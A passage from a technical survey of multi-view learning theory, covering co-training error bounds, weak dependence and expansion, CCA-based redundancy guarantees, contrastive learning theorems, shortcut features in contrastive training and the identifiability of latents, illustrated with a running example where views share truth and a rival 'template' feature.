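The bound is simplest with two classes, unlimited data and classifiers that always give an answer. Take the items that the second classifier puts in class *i*, and let *d* be the fraction of them on which the first classifier disagrees. Let *r* be the fraction that really belong to class *i*, and let *e* be the first classifier's error rate on that class. By independence, *e* is the same whatever the second classifier's answer is, so these errors alone produce disagreement on a fraction *re* of the items. Hence *e* ≤ *d*/*r*. The agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, 1 − 2*d*, cannot exceed *r*, because on items from the other class the first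 classifier disagrees at least as often as it agrees. Together these give

*e* ≤ *d*/(1 − 2*d*)

If the classifiers disagree on 5% of the items, the error is at most about 5.6%. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the classifiers. It also covers classifiers that abstain, which partly justifies using only confident predictions in co-training.

The condition must hold for every class, which excludes classifiers that always give the same answer. The condition doesn't determine which output stands for which class. Dasgupta and colleagues note that unlabelled data can't determine this either, and they would use a small number of labels to match outputs to classes.

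Two classifiers that follow the template have *d* = 0, so anyone who applied the bound to them would conclude that they make no errors, when they are wrong about truth half the time. The example violates the bound's independence assumption, so it doesn't refute the bound, but the violation doesn't show in the disagreement rate. Dasgupta and colleagues describe independence as at best approximately true in practice. They propose allowing the views to share a small amount of information beyond the class, which is close to the redundancy assumptions that theorists developed from 2007.

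### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced independence with a condition called weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it as follows. Let *S*₁ be any set of positive cases as they appear in the first view, and *S*₂ any set of positive cases as they appear in the second. For some α > 0 (unrelated to the error rate above),

Pr(*S*₂ | *S*₁) ≥ α Pr(*S*₂)

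If the views were independent, α would be 1. With a smaller α, an observation in one view can make an observation in the other much less likely, but never impossible.

The template in the earlier example violates this condition, because a page with A in one view never has B in the other. Suppose instead that the two views show the same template on only 90% of pages. Among true pages with A in the page text, 10% now have B in the links, compared with 50% of true pages overall, so weak dependence holds with α = 0.2. Classifiers that follow truth then agree more often than classifiers that follow the template, on 100% of pages rather than 90%.

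Searching for the pair of classifiers that disagree least would thus find truth, if we exclude rules that give every page the same label. But a link classifier trained on the starting labels still learns the template, because those labels match the template as seen in the links on 66% of pages (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and truth on 60%. Classifiers for the template would also agree more often than those for truth if the views showed truth imperfectly and the best classifiers for it disagreed on 15% of pages.

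### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues pointed out that independence and weak dependence are such strong assumptions that co-training could succeed in a single round under either one. This leaves it unclear why the original algorithm takes 30 rounds. They found a condition, which they call expansion, under which repeated rounds are necessary.

Suppose each classifier has a set of positive cases about which it is confident. The positive cases are ε-expanding if, for any two such sets,

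Pr(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)]

When exactly one classifier is confident about a case, it can provide a training label for the other. Expansion guarantees that such cases keep appearing until the two classifiers have covered nearly all the positives. Without expansion, the process could stall with many positives still unlabelled.

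Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the page texts and the link texts each fall into clusters. Under independence, a page from one positive cluster could have links from any positive cluster. If each page cluster instead occurs with only three link clusters, weak dependence fails because most combinations never occur. But if the connections are well spread, as random ones usually are, a label on one page reaches its whole cluster, then three link clusters, then the other page clusters that occur with those, and eventually all the positives. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Only the positive class has to expand, which suits problems where the positives have something in common and the negatives are everything else.

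The proof makes much stronger assumptions about the learners than Blum and Mitchell's did. The learners must never be confident and wrong, so the initial confident sets may contain only positive cases. The starting rule in the template example is wrong on 40% of pages, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

Balcan and colleagues also estimated what happens if the views disagree about the class of a small fraction of items. At first the confident sets grow exponentially, while the proportion of correct cases in them falls only slowly. Once the sets cover most of the positives, they grow mainly by adding negatives, and accuracy can drop fast. In simulations with 5,000 items, accuracy on the positives rose as accuracy on the negatives fell. Expansion describes how far labels spread, so it helps only if they start in the right class and rarely spread to the other. Researchers have since applied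 the idea of expansion to language models.

### Co-training as a path through a graph

Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, looked for a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to succeed. They drew one graph for each view, joining two items if that view gave good reason to think they had the same label. Labels spread along the edges of one graph, then the other.

In an example with four web pages, the text connects page 1 to page 2 and page 3 to page 4, and the links connect page 2 to page 3. A label on page 1 reaches page 2 through the text, page 3 through the links and page 4 through the text again. With either view alone, the label would not reach all four pages. Wang and Zhou prove that when no connection joins items from different classes, co-training labels every item correctly if and only if each item has a path to a labelled item in the combined graph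 of both views.

Real graphs contain wrong lines, so Wang and Zhou add a second condition: wherever labels reach a new group of items, correctly labelled items must have more influence than wrongly labelled ones. When the groups are nearly pure, independence and weak dependence each guarantee both conditions.

Anyone with the data can check whether the paths exist, but checking that the correct influences outweigh the wrong ones requires the true labels. A graph based on the template would have many paths, but about half the pages in each of its groups would be true.

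### Do real views satisfy the assumptions?

Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, compared text data that divide naturally into two independent views with data that do not. Methods that used a natural division outperformed methods that ignored it. When there was no natural division, co-training on an artificial one still sometimes outperformed methods that used no division. The latter result encouraged people to split features at random, although text is especially well suited to this because many different words in a document indicate the same topic.

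Du, Ling and Zhou tested both assumptions directly in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* They scored sufficiency by how far classifiers trained on the views fell short of 100% accuracy. For independence, they took the items in one class, tried to predict each feature of one view from the whole of the other, and scored how much this improved on always guessing the feature's most common value. On both measures, a lower score means the assumption is closer to holding. On Blum and Mitchell's web pages the two scores were 0.12 and 0.15, which Du and colleagues consider low enough to explain why co-training works there.

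They then took 30 standard data sets that have no natural views and randomly split the features of each in 20 ways. Co-training significantly improved on training with the labelled data alone for 137 of the 600 splits, made no significant difference for 331, and did worse for 132. It always helped when the sufficiency score was below 0.08 and the independence score below 0.22, but all the splits in that range came from two data sets. In both, nearly any single feature predicts the class well, so it is hard to say how much the independence score contributed.

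Searching for the split with the lowest total score gave much better results, as long as the search could use all the labels. Co-training then helped on 13 data sets and hurt on 1. When Du and colleagues repeated the search with only the small labelled sets that co-training is meant for, co-training helped on 8 and hurt on 5. An older method that doesn't use views had the same record.

The independence score was misleading on small samples. On 28 of the 30 data sets, it was essentially zero, which would normally mean that the views are independent. But with so few examples, a classifier can't learn to predict one view from the other even when they are closely related, so related views look independent.

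The same problem appeared on an artificial data set with two known views of ten features each. With 1,000 labelled examples, the search put all but one feature in the right view. With only 20, it mixed the two views thoroughly, yet the resulting split still had an independence score of zero. This score may be a weak test even with plenty of data, because a simpler method also scored zero on the full 1,000 examples after putting five features from each true view on each side. Only the sufficiency score showed that this split was worse than the true one.

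A small labelled set can't establish that the assumptions hold, so another option is to choose more carefully which items to label. Muslea (2001) combined a form of co-training with requests for labels on the most ambiguous items. This clearly outperformed four methods that used just as many labels, across 60 text problems with varying degrees of dependence and conflict between the views. In the template example, a label on a true page with template B would be especially informative, because it would distinguish truth from the template. But if the program treats an item as ambiguous only when the two classifiers disagree, it would never request that label once both had learned the template.

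## Guarantees from redundancy, and the labels they still need (2007–2021)

Co-training theory had gradually weakened the assumption of conditional independence, but it still required each view to be enough to classify nearly every item. *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Kakade and Foster, 2007) dropped both requirements and assumed only that a second view adds little information about the target beyond what the first provides. Both views can then be noisy, and they can share any amount of information unrelated to the target.

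### Regression in the canonical basis

Kakade and Foster studied linear regression, where the target *y* is a number and a predictor is a weighted sum of measurements. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the best such predictors from the first and second view alone, and *f* the best from both together. With "loss" standing for the average squared error, they assume

loss(*f*₁) − loss(*f*) ≤ ε and loss(*f*₂) − loss(*f*) ≤ ε

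All three losses may be large, as long as they are close to one another. It follows that *f*₁ and *f*₂ nearly agree, with an average squared difference of at most 4ε.

The method begins with CCA on unlabelled data. This rewrites each view as a list of coordinates with variance 1, where the *i*-th coordinate of one view has correlation ρᵢ with the *i*-th coordinate of the other and no correlation with the rest. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ give the *i*-th coordinates the weights *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, those coordinates add the following amount to the average squared difference:

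*aᵢ*² + *bᵢ*² − 2ρᵢ*aᵢbᵢ* = (1 − ρᵢ)(*aᵢ*² + *bᵢ*²) + ρᵢ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

The total is at most 4ε, so the sum of (1 − ρᵢ)*aᵢ*² is too. In other words, the best predictor can't put much weight on coordinates that the views barely share, and a learner can shrink those weights without much harm. Kakade and Foster estimate each weight from *n* labelled examples, by averaging the product of the coordinate and the target, and then multiply it by ρᵢ. If *y*² averages at most 1 for every input, the expected loss exceeds that of *f*₁ by at most

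4ε + Σρᵢ²/*n*

The first term is the error from shrinking the weights, and more labels don't reduce it. The second is sampling error. Without the shrinkage, the number of coordinates would replace Σρᵢ². Suppose a view has 1,000 coordinates, of which ten have a correlation of 0.9 with the other view and the rest have 0.1. Then Σρᵢ² is 18, and 360 labels bring the second term down to 0.05. Without the unlabelled data, it would be about 2.8, which is too large to be useful for a target whose variance is 1.

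Labels also settle the earlier example in which two views share truth with a correlation of 0.5 and a rival with 0.8. CCA ranks the rival first. But if people label items for truth, coded +1 or −1, the rival's coordinate has no correlation with the labels, and its estimated weight tends to zero. The weight on truth tends to half its best value, because ρ = 0.5. The loss is then 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the best predictor from that view and 1 for always guessing zero. If people had labelled the rival instead, the same coordinates and the same shrinkage would have produced a predictor of the rival. (The theorem is too loose to guarantee any of this. Here ε is 1/6, so 4ε allows a loss above 1.)

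In *Multi-View Dimensionality Reduction via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Foster, Kakade and Zhang (2008) use a simpler procedure that discards every coordinate whose correlation is below a threshold, then runs ordinary regression on the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, this loses at most 8ε of the target's variance. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would discard truth and keep the rival, and no number of labels could then recover truth.

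They also prove a result that doesn't need redundancy. Suppose *k* hidden variables account linearly for all the correlation among the two views and the target, and each view carries some information about every combination of those variables. Then exactly *k* coordinates have a nonzero correlation, and regression on those coordinates loses nothing. They span the subspace that Bach and Jordan could identify, though not the directions inside it. Regression doesn't need the directions, because a weighted sum of rotated coordinates can express anything that a weighted sum of the original ones can.

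### Redundancy measured in information

Kakade and Foster's condition applies only to linear predictors and squared error. In 2008, Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, stated a version that applies to predictors of any kind:

I(*Y*; *X*₂ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and I(*Y*; *X*₁ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

*Y* is the target, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the views. The conditional mutual information I(*A*; *B* | *C*) measures how much learning *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*, on average, for someone who already knows *C*. For course pages, I(*Y*; *X*₂ | *X*₁) is the information about *Y* that the link text would add for someone who had already read the page.

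Under Blum and Mitchell's assumption that either view alone determines the class, both quantities are zero, because the other view has nothing to add. They can also be zero when the views are unreliable in the same way, like two photocopies of one smudged document. They are even zero for a target unrelated to either view. For example, the views are perfectly redundant for the result of a coin tossed after someone wrote the page, since neither gives any information about it.

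Sridharan and Kakade prove that, for any loss between 0 and 1, the best predictor using one view does at most √ε worse than the best predictor using both. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two probability distributions can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. The square root makes the guarantee rather weak, since an ε of 0.01 still allows an extra loss of 0.1.

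Their learning algorithm uses unlabelled data to discard every pair of predictors, one per view, that disagrees too much. It then chooses the remaining pair with the lowest error on the labelled data. If the predictors are flexible enough and the loss is suitable, at least one remaining pair has an average loss within √ε of the best possible. Because fewer pairs remain, choosing among them takes fewer labels. Some related methods penalise disagreement instead of forbidding it. Sridharan and Kakade show that the penalty in these methods can grow in proportion to 1/√ε, so it can be arbitrarily large when the views are perfectly redundant.

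Without its labelled step, this algorithm would return all the remaining pairs, including every pair of identical constants, since these never disagree. Redundancy is a condition on *Y*, but the test for disagreement does not use *Y*.

### Learning to recognise matching views

Contrastive learning replaces CCA's weighted sums with functions that a neural network learns. The network trains on matching pairs of views, such as neighbouring sentences or two crops of one photograph, and on mismatched pairs that combine views of different items.

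Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2021), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, define the task as follows. Draw two items at random and toss a fair coin. On heads, present both views of the first item and set *C* = +1. On tails, present the first view of the first item with the second view of the other, and set *C* = −1. Then train a function *f* to minimise

E[log(1 + exp(−*C* *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂)))]

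This loss is small when *f* is large and positive for matching pairs and large and negative for mismatched ones. The coin flip determines *C*, so nobody has to label anything.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best *f* is the logarithm of the odds that a pair matches. Because the coin is fair, those odds are

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) / (*p*(*x*₁)*p*(*x*₂))

This ratio is how often two views occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent. In the template example from co-training, there are four equally common combinations of truth and template, and both views of a page always show the same one. So *g* is (1/4)/(1/16) = 4 for two views with the same combination and 0 otherwise.

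### What redundancy guarantees

Tosh and colleagues measure the redundancy of a target *Y* by two numbers:

ε₁ = E[(E[*Y*|*X*₁] − E[*Y*|*X*₁, *X*₂])²] and ε₂ = E[(E[*Y*|*X*₂] − E[*Y*|*X*₁, *X*₂])²]

E[*Y*|*X*₁] is the best prediction of *Y* from the first view, and it need not be linear. Both numbers are small if each view predicts *Y* almost as well as the two together. This follows from Sridharan and Kakade's condition, because ε₁ is at most half of I(*Y*; *X*₂ | *X*₁) when *Y* lies between −1 and 1, a result of Wu and Verdú that Tosh and colleagues cite.

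The proof starts with a roundabout way to predict *Y*. Given *x*₁, consider all the second views that might accompany it, predict *Y* from each of those, and average the predictions:

*μ*(*x*₁) = E[E[*Y*|*X*₂] | *X*₁ = *x*₁]

This loses little information if the views are redundant. The direct prediction E[*Y*|*X*₁] is the average of E[*Y*|*X*₁, *X*₂] over the second views that might accompany *x*₁, and *μ* is the average of E[*Y*|*X*₂] over the same views. The squared difference between two averages is never more than the average squared difference, so the mean squared difference between *μ* and the direct prediction is at most ε₂. The mean squared difference between the direct prediction and the two-view prediction is ε₁. The mean squared difference between *μ* and the two-view prediction is therefore at most (√ε₁ + √ε₂)², which is 0.04 if ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01.

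Contrastive learning makes it possible to compute *μ* with a linear predictor. Averaging over the second views that accompany *x*₁ is the same as averaging over all second views, each weighted by *g*. Tosh and colleagues therefore take *m* random second views *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, which they call landmarks, and represent *x*₁ by the list

*φ*(*x*₁) = (*g*(*x*₁, *z*₁), …, *g*(*x*₁, *z*ₘ))

If the *i*-th entry gets the weight E[*Y*|*zᵢ*]/*m*, the weighted sum is a sample average that approaches *μ*(*x*₁) as *m* grows. The main theorem adds the error from having only *m* landmarks. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a list of weights *w* such that

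E[(*w* · *φ*(*X*₁) − E[*Y*|*X*₁, *X*₂])²] ≤ (√ε₁ + √ε₂ + √εₘ)²

εₘ = 2 Var(E[*Y*|*X*₂′] *g*(*X*₁, *X*₂′)) / ⌊*m*/log₂(1/δ)⌋

Here *X*₂′ is the second view of an unrelated item, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. So a linear predictor on the learned representation does nearly as well as the best predictor of any kind that uses both views. In the template example, where the target is truth, coded as +1 or −1, ε₁ and ε₂ are zero and the variance is 4. With 1,000 landmarks and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.035.

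The same researchers had introduced the landmark method in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020), where they assumed that documents are generated from a mixture of topics. The 2021 theorem does not require any such assumption about how the data are generated.

### One representation, many targets

Neither *g* nor *φ* depends on *Y*. Tosh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because one representation then serves every target for which the views are redundant. But the weights depend on *Y* through E[*Y*|*zᵢ*], and the theorem establishes only that good weights exist, so finding them requires labels.

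Suppose we take one landmark from each of the four groups of pages in the template example. A page's representation is then 4 in the entry for its own group and 0 in the other three. Up to a factor of 1/4, these weights give exact predictors of three different targets:

| Landmark's group | Truth | Template | "True with A or false with B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| True, B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
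| False, A | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| False, B | −1 | −1 | +1 |

All three targets are perfectly redundant, and the theorem applies equally to each. A linear predictor can express any of the sixteen labellings that were compatible in co-training. No single entry of the representation corresponds to truth or to the template. The first entry, for instance, picks out true claims on pages that use template A.

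One correct label from each group is enough to determine the weights for truth. This improves on co-training, in which the most confident early predictions could lead both classifiers to the template even when the labels were correct. But regression can't correct labels that fit a rival better than they fit truth, so the labels from the earlier starting rule would still produce the template. And if people can label only pages on which truth and the template agree, the weights for the other two groups are still undetermined.

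### Two routes through conditional independence

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, obtained an earlier guarantee from a stronger assumption. They assume that the two items in a matching pair are drawn independently from one hidden class, and that the later classification tasks use those same classes. Their network turns each item *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), and training pushes *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁺) above *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁻), where *x*⁺ matches *x* and *x*⁻ is a random item.

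In effect, the network has to classify *x* by comparing it with one random example from its own class and one random item that may come from any class. Comparing *x* with the averages of the two classes is no harder. So if the contrastive loss *L* is low, a classifier that uses class averages also has a low loss, at most (*L* − τ)/(1 − τ) plus sampling error. Here τ is the probability that the random item comes from the same class as *x*, which makes the task impossible.

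Only labels can show which items to average, but a few may be enough. Arora and colleagues treated 3,029 Wikipedia articles as classes, and the task was to tell which of two articles a sentence came from. Averaging five labelled sentences per article gave 96.9% accuracy, compared with 97.7% using all the labelled sentences. But they had built the matching pairs by drawing sentences from the same article, and in a similar experiment on photographs they paired images of the same class. These experiments therefore test the theorem where its assumption holds by construction, and the pairing already contains the information about which classes matter.

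Even under this assumption, contrastive training can select a useless representation. Arora and colleagues describe a representation that separates two classes perfectly but spreads the items of each class widely. If the only alternative maps every item to zero, training selects that alternative, because the spread raises the loss of the first representation. CCA rescales its coordinates, so it avoids this particular problem.

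Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, dispense with mismatched pairs and train a network to predict the second view from the first. If the views are independent given the class *y*, the best prediction is

E[*X*₂|*x*₁] = Σ P(*y*|*x*₁) E[*X*₂|*y*], summed over the classes

This is a sum of the second view's class averages, weighted by the probability of each class. If no class average is a linear combination of the others, a linear function can recover the probabilities from this sum. The number of labels needed then grows with the number of classes rather than with the complexity of the network.

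Lee and colleagues then let the views share a second latent. Their example is a network that fills in the front of a building from the rest of the picture, which requires knowing the architectural style and the position of the windows as well as the fact that it is a building. If the target has *k* values and the extra latent has *m*, the number of labels needed grows with *km*. On the template pages *km* is 4, one for each group. A rival latent therefore raises the number of labels needed, but the target can still be learned if there are labels for it. Any dependence between the views that the two latents don't explain adds to the error.

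In a test on real images, Lee and colleagues hid the faces in school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 and trained a network to restore them, without using the dates. A linear predictor using the restored faces estimated a portrait's year better than predictors that used the visible part of the picture directly. The restored faces presumably also reflected other features, such as the sitter's sex, and the linear predictor needed dated portraits to learn to estimate the year.

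### The leading shared functions

Two crops of one photograph share far more than the class of the object in it. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* that such views are independent only given the photograph itself, and that a latent variable that complicated makes the earlier guarantees nearly empty. They use a graph instead, as Blum and Mitchell did. Its points are all possible crops and distortions, and a line joins two points that can come from the same photograph. Two French bulldogs that look quite different may still be connected through a chain of intermediate bulldogs, while few chains lead from dogs to cats.

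They train a network on the loss

−2E[*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁺)] + E[(*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁻))²]

This is closely related to the ratio *g*. Weighting unrelated pairs by *g* turns an average over them into an average over matching pairs. Adding the constant E[*g*(*x*, *x*⁻)²] to the loss therefore completes a square:

E[(*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁻) − *g*(*x*, *x*⁻))²]

So training fits the product of two lists, each with *k* entries, to the same ratio that the landmarks use. One can write the ratio as a sum,

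*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 + ρ₁*u*₁(*x*₁)*v*₁(*x*₂) + ρ₂*u*₂(*x*₁)*v*₂(*x*₂) + …

where *u*₁ and *v*₁ are the most highly correlated functions of the two views, and the later pairs follow in order of correlation, as in CCA. The best fit keeps the *k* largest terms, including the constant. Contrastive learning with this loss is therefore a form of CCA with arbitrary functions in place of weighted sums. Lee and colleagues show that nonlinear CCA finds the same functions and has a similar guarantee.

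HaoChen and colleagues prove that if the graph has at most *m* well-connected clusters and few lines cross between classes, a representation with enough entries beyond *m* supports an accurate linear classifier. The number of labels needed to train it grows in proportion to the number of entries. A class may be any union of clusters, so *m* clusters allow 2*ᵐ* two-way classifications, and the guarantee covers all of them. Training recovers the leading functions only up to an invertible matrix, which can mix them arbitrarily. A linear classifier can undo the mixing, but someone inspecting the entries one at a time would have no reason to expect any of them to be the intended feature.

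A representation with too few entries can miss truth entirely. Consider again the views that share a rival with a correlation of 0.8 and truth with a correlation of 0.5, and suppose that all the variables are normally distributed. The rival's measurement has a correlation of 0.8 across the views, its square has one of 0.64, and its cube has one of 0.51 after we subtract the part that the measurement itself predicts. All three correlations are higher than truth's, so these functions enter the representation first. The first four entries would be the constant and the three functions of the rival, and truth would enter only with the fifth. Since the rival is independent of truth, no amount of labelling could extract truth from a representation with only four entries.

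One of Lee and colleagues' error bounds weakens under this kind of competition. For a target with *k* classes and a representation with *k* functions, the bound includes a term proportional to α/(1 − ρₖ), where α is the error rate of the best classifiers that use one view. On the template pages, truth, the template and their combination all have a correlation of 1, so ρ₂ = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing for a representation with two functions.

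### Contrast pairs without the labelled step

The two texts of a contrast pair differ only in their last word, so either one is enough to identify the question. If there are *N* equally common questions and the network may use any function of the texts, *g* is *N* when two texts come from the same question and 0 otherwise. Every property of the question is then perfectly redundant, including its correct answer, its topic and its first letter.

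The representation has, in effect, a separate entry for each question. A linear predictor on it can express any assignment of answers, including the correct one, so labels for some questions give no information about the rest. Tosh and colleagues' theorem still holds but is no longer useful. The variance in εₘ is about *N*, so there must be more landmarks than questions. Another of their theorems, which allows for imperfect training, multiplies the training error by (1 + *g*ₘₐₓ)⁴, where *g*ₘₐₓ is the largest value of *g*. With 400 questions, this factor is about 26 billion. Kakade and Foster's bound has the same weakness for linear predictors. If the activations of the two texts had correlations near 1 in all 4,096 directions, Σρᵢ² would be close to 4,096, and the unlabelled pairs would barely reduce the number of labels needed.

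These guarantees are useful only if the views share the target and little else. Even then, finding the target within the representation without labels requires some other method. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) partly solves this by forbidding negative entries. If matching views are independent given a fine-grained class and the classes overlap little, this constraint removes the arbitrary mixing, and the method recovers the classes up to their order and scale. On the template pages, it would return the four groups as four separate entries. Two of these groups together contain the true statements, but four groups can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the other two divisions give the template and "true with A or false with B".

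## When views share the wrong feature: choice of views and identifiability (2019–2024)

An ideal contrastive representation of the template pages contains both truth and the template, so a few labels are enough to pick out truth. But trained networks often lose some of the shared features. In experiments with images in 2020 and 2021, networks whose views shared two features tended to learn the easier one and discard the other. Classifiers trained on the networks' output with labels for the discarded feature could barely detect it.

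### Shared features compete

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) made short videos of a handwritten digit drifting across a photograph. The first view was ten frames of a video. The second was a single image that kept some features of a later frame (the digit, its position, the background, or a combination), while the other features were chosen at random. After contrastive training, they froze the network and used labels to train a simple predictor of each feature from the network's output.

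| What the views share | Digit errors | Background errors | Error in position (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

There are ten digits and ten kinds of background, so guessing either is wrong about 90% of the time. When the views shared only the digit, the network learned it fairly well. When they also shared the background, digit errors rose almost to the level of guessing, although the digit was as redundant as before. Sharing the digit interfered with learning position in the same way. The position error was 4.0 pixels when the views shared only position, but 13.7 when they also shared the digit, no better than when position differed between the views.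 A network trained with labels from the start got only 3.4% of digits wrong, so the background photograph didn't make the digits illegible. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more information and that the network uses it as a shortcut for matching the views.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found the same effect in larger networks. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method whose views are two random crops of one image, usually with distorted colours. In one experiment each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. Accuracy on the fixed-size digit was 98.7% when both were the same size, 87.5% when the other was 50 pixels wide, and 24.9% when it was 60. At 80 pixels, accuracy was 20.3%, not much better than the 16.5% for an untrained network. Accuracy on the other digit stayed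 near 99%, and networks trained with labels classified both digits accurately at every size.

Views can share several features without harm. When Chen and colleagues placed eight digits of equal size in each image, the network recognised single digits as well as a network trained on one digit per image. Problems arise when one feature is much more prominent or easier to learn than another.

The easy feature can be meaningless. Chen and colleagues added a random number to each image as extra colour channels and kept it identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a number with fewer than 15 bits was enough to stop the network from learning anything about the photographs.

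The training task explains why so little information can have this effect. The network has to pick out the matching view from *K* candidates, and its loss *L* satisfies

I(*X*₁; *X*₂) ≥ log *K* − *L*

where I(*X*₁; *X*₂) is the information that the views share. Since *L* can't fall below zero, the right-hand side can't exceed log *K*, which is ten bits for 1,024 candidates. Once an easy feature has supplied about ten bits, the network gains little by learning a harder one. Chen and colleagues note that the number of candidates must grow exponentially with the number of bits to be learned, so 30 bits would require more than a billion.

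### A lower loss can mean a worse representation

Better training would not necessarily solve the problem. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, considered images generated from several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere with the same dimensions as the network's output. With unlimited candidates, the contrastive loss is lowest when a network gives matching views the same output and spreads the outputs of different images evenly. A network that outputs only the colour meets both conditions, as does one that outputs only the shape. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for each feature, some network with the lowest possible loss keeps it and another discards it.

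Real features would rarely fill the output so neatly, but an experiment gave a similar result. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Networks with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Choosing among these networks by their loss would therefore have favoured the ones that relied on colour.

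Making the candidates harder to tell apart could change which feature the network learned. If the mismatched images have nearly the same colour as the original, colour no longer identifies the match, so the network has to use shape or texture, but it then encodes colour less well. Robinson and colleagues prove that if all the images in a comparison have the same value of some feature, any network that minimises the loss discards that feature.

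To fix this, they lowered the score of the matching pair by a fixed amount and raised the scores of the mismatched pairs, so that a feature that barely separates them is no longer enough. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one made colour, shape and texture all easier to read from the representation. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%. The method helps a representation contain more features, but picking out the intended one still requires labels.

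### Sharing only what the task needs

Tian and colleagues argued that one should instead remove the competing features from the views. For an item *X* with a target *Y*, they proposed choosing the two views that

minimise I(*X*₁; *X*₂), subject to I(*X*₁; *Y*) = I(*X*₂; *Y*) = I(*X*; *Y*)

The constraint means that each view alone keeps everything the item reveals about the target. The other view then has nothing to add, which is Sridharan and Kakade's redundancy condition with ε = 0. In that case the shared information splits into two parts:

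I(*X*₁; *X*₂) = I(*X*₂; *Y*) + I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *Y*)

The constraint fixes the first part, so the best views reduce the second to zero, which makes them conditionally independent given the target. Co-training theorists had assumed this condition, but here it is a goal for designing views. On the template pages, the views share one bit about truth and one about the template. Choosing the template at random in one view would remove the template bit and leave truth as the only shared feature.

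This recipe requires knowing *Y*. Someone interested in the template would follow the same rule and remove truth. Tian and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained a network to produce the views. The network recoloured each photograph, and one colour channel became the first view and the other two became the second. When they trained it only to reduce the information the views shared, training was unstable and usually removed too much. Starting from one standard colour scheme, this training lowered object recognition accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Adding 5,000 labelled images, so that the network could keep the information about the object, raised accuracy to 87.0%. Starting from ordinary red, green and blue channels, accuracy was 81.5% with the original views, 82.4% with views learned without labels and 86.0% with views learned with them.

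### What single items leave open

These experiments show what networks tend to learn, but not what the data could determine in principle. That depends on identifiability, which means that the data and the assumptions leave only one answer. In 2018, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that one view of each item, without further assumptions, leaves more than one answer.

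Suppose truth *t* and a rival *r* are independent, and each is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. We can convert both to normally distributed variables, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, as in Bach and Jordan's model, and convert the results back. The two new latents are also independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, but each depends on both *t* and *r*. For example, an item with *t* = 0.84 and *r* = 0.50 gets the new values 0.76 and 0.76. Any process that generates the data from *t* and *r* has an equivalent that starts from the new pair, recovers *t* and *r*, and then continues as before. Both processes produce the same data, so we cannot use the data to justify preferring *t*.

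Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such replacements exist whenever there are two or more independent continuous latents. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers data in general, while real data may have structure that helps, and some models may naturally converge on the right latents.

To see how much such tendencies help, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known latents, using six methods meant to give each latent its own entry in the representation. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models did this. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. When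 they applied the best settings from one data set to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59% of trials.

### Recovering what stays the same

A second view can supply the missing assumption if some latents stay the same between the views and all the others can change. The main result comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call the unchanged latents content and the others style, and they make these assumptions:

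- Each view is a smooth function of its latents, and the view determines all of their values.
- The latents are continuous, and almost every combination of values can occur.
- The content is exactly the same in both views.
- Every style latent has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and can then take any value close to its old one.
- The network's output has as many entries as there are content latents.

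The latents need not be independent, and content may influence style. The network *g* turns each view into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E[‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖²] − H(*g*(*x*))

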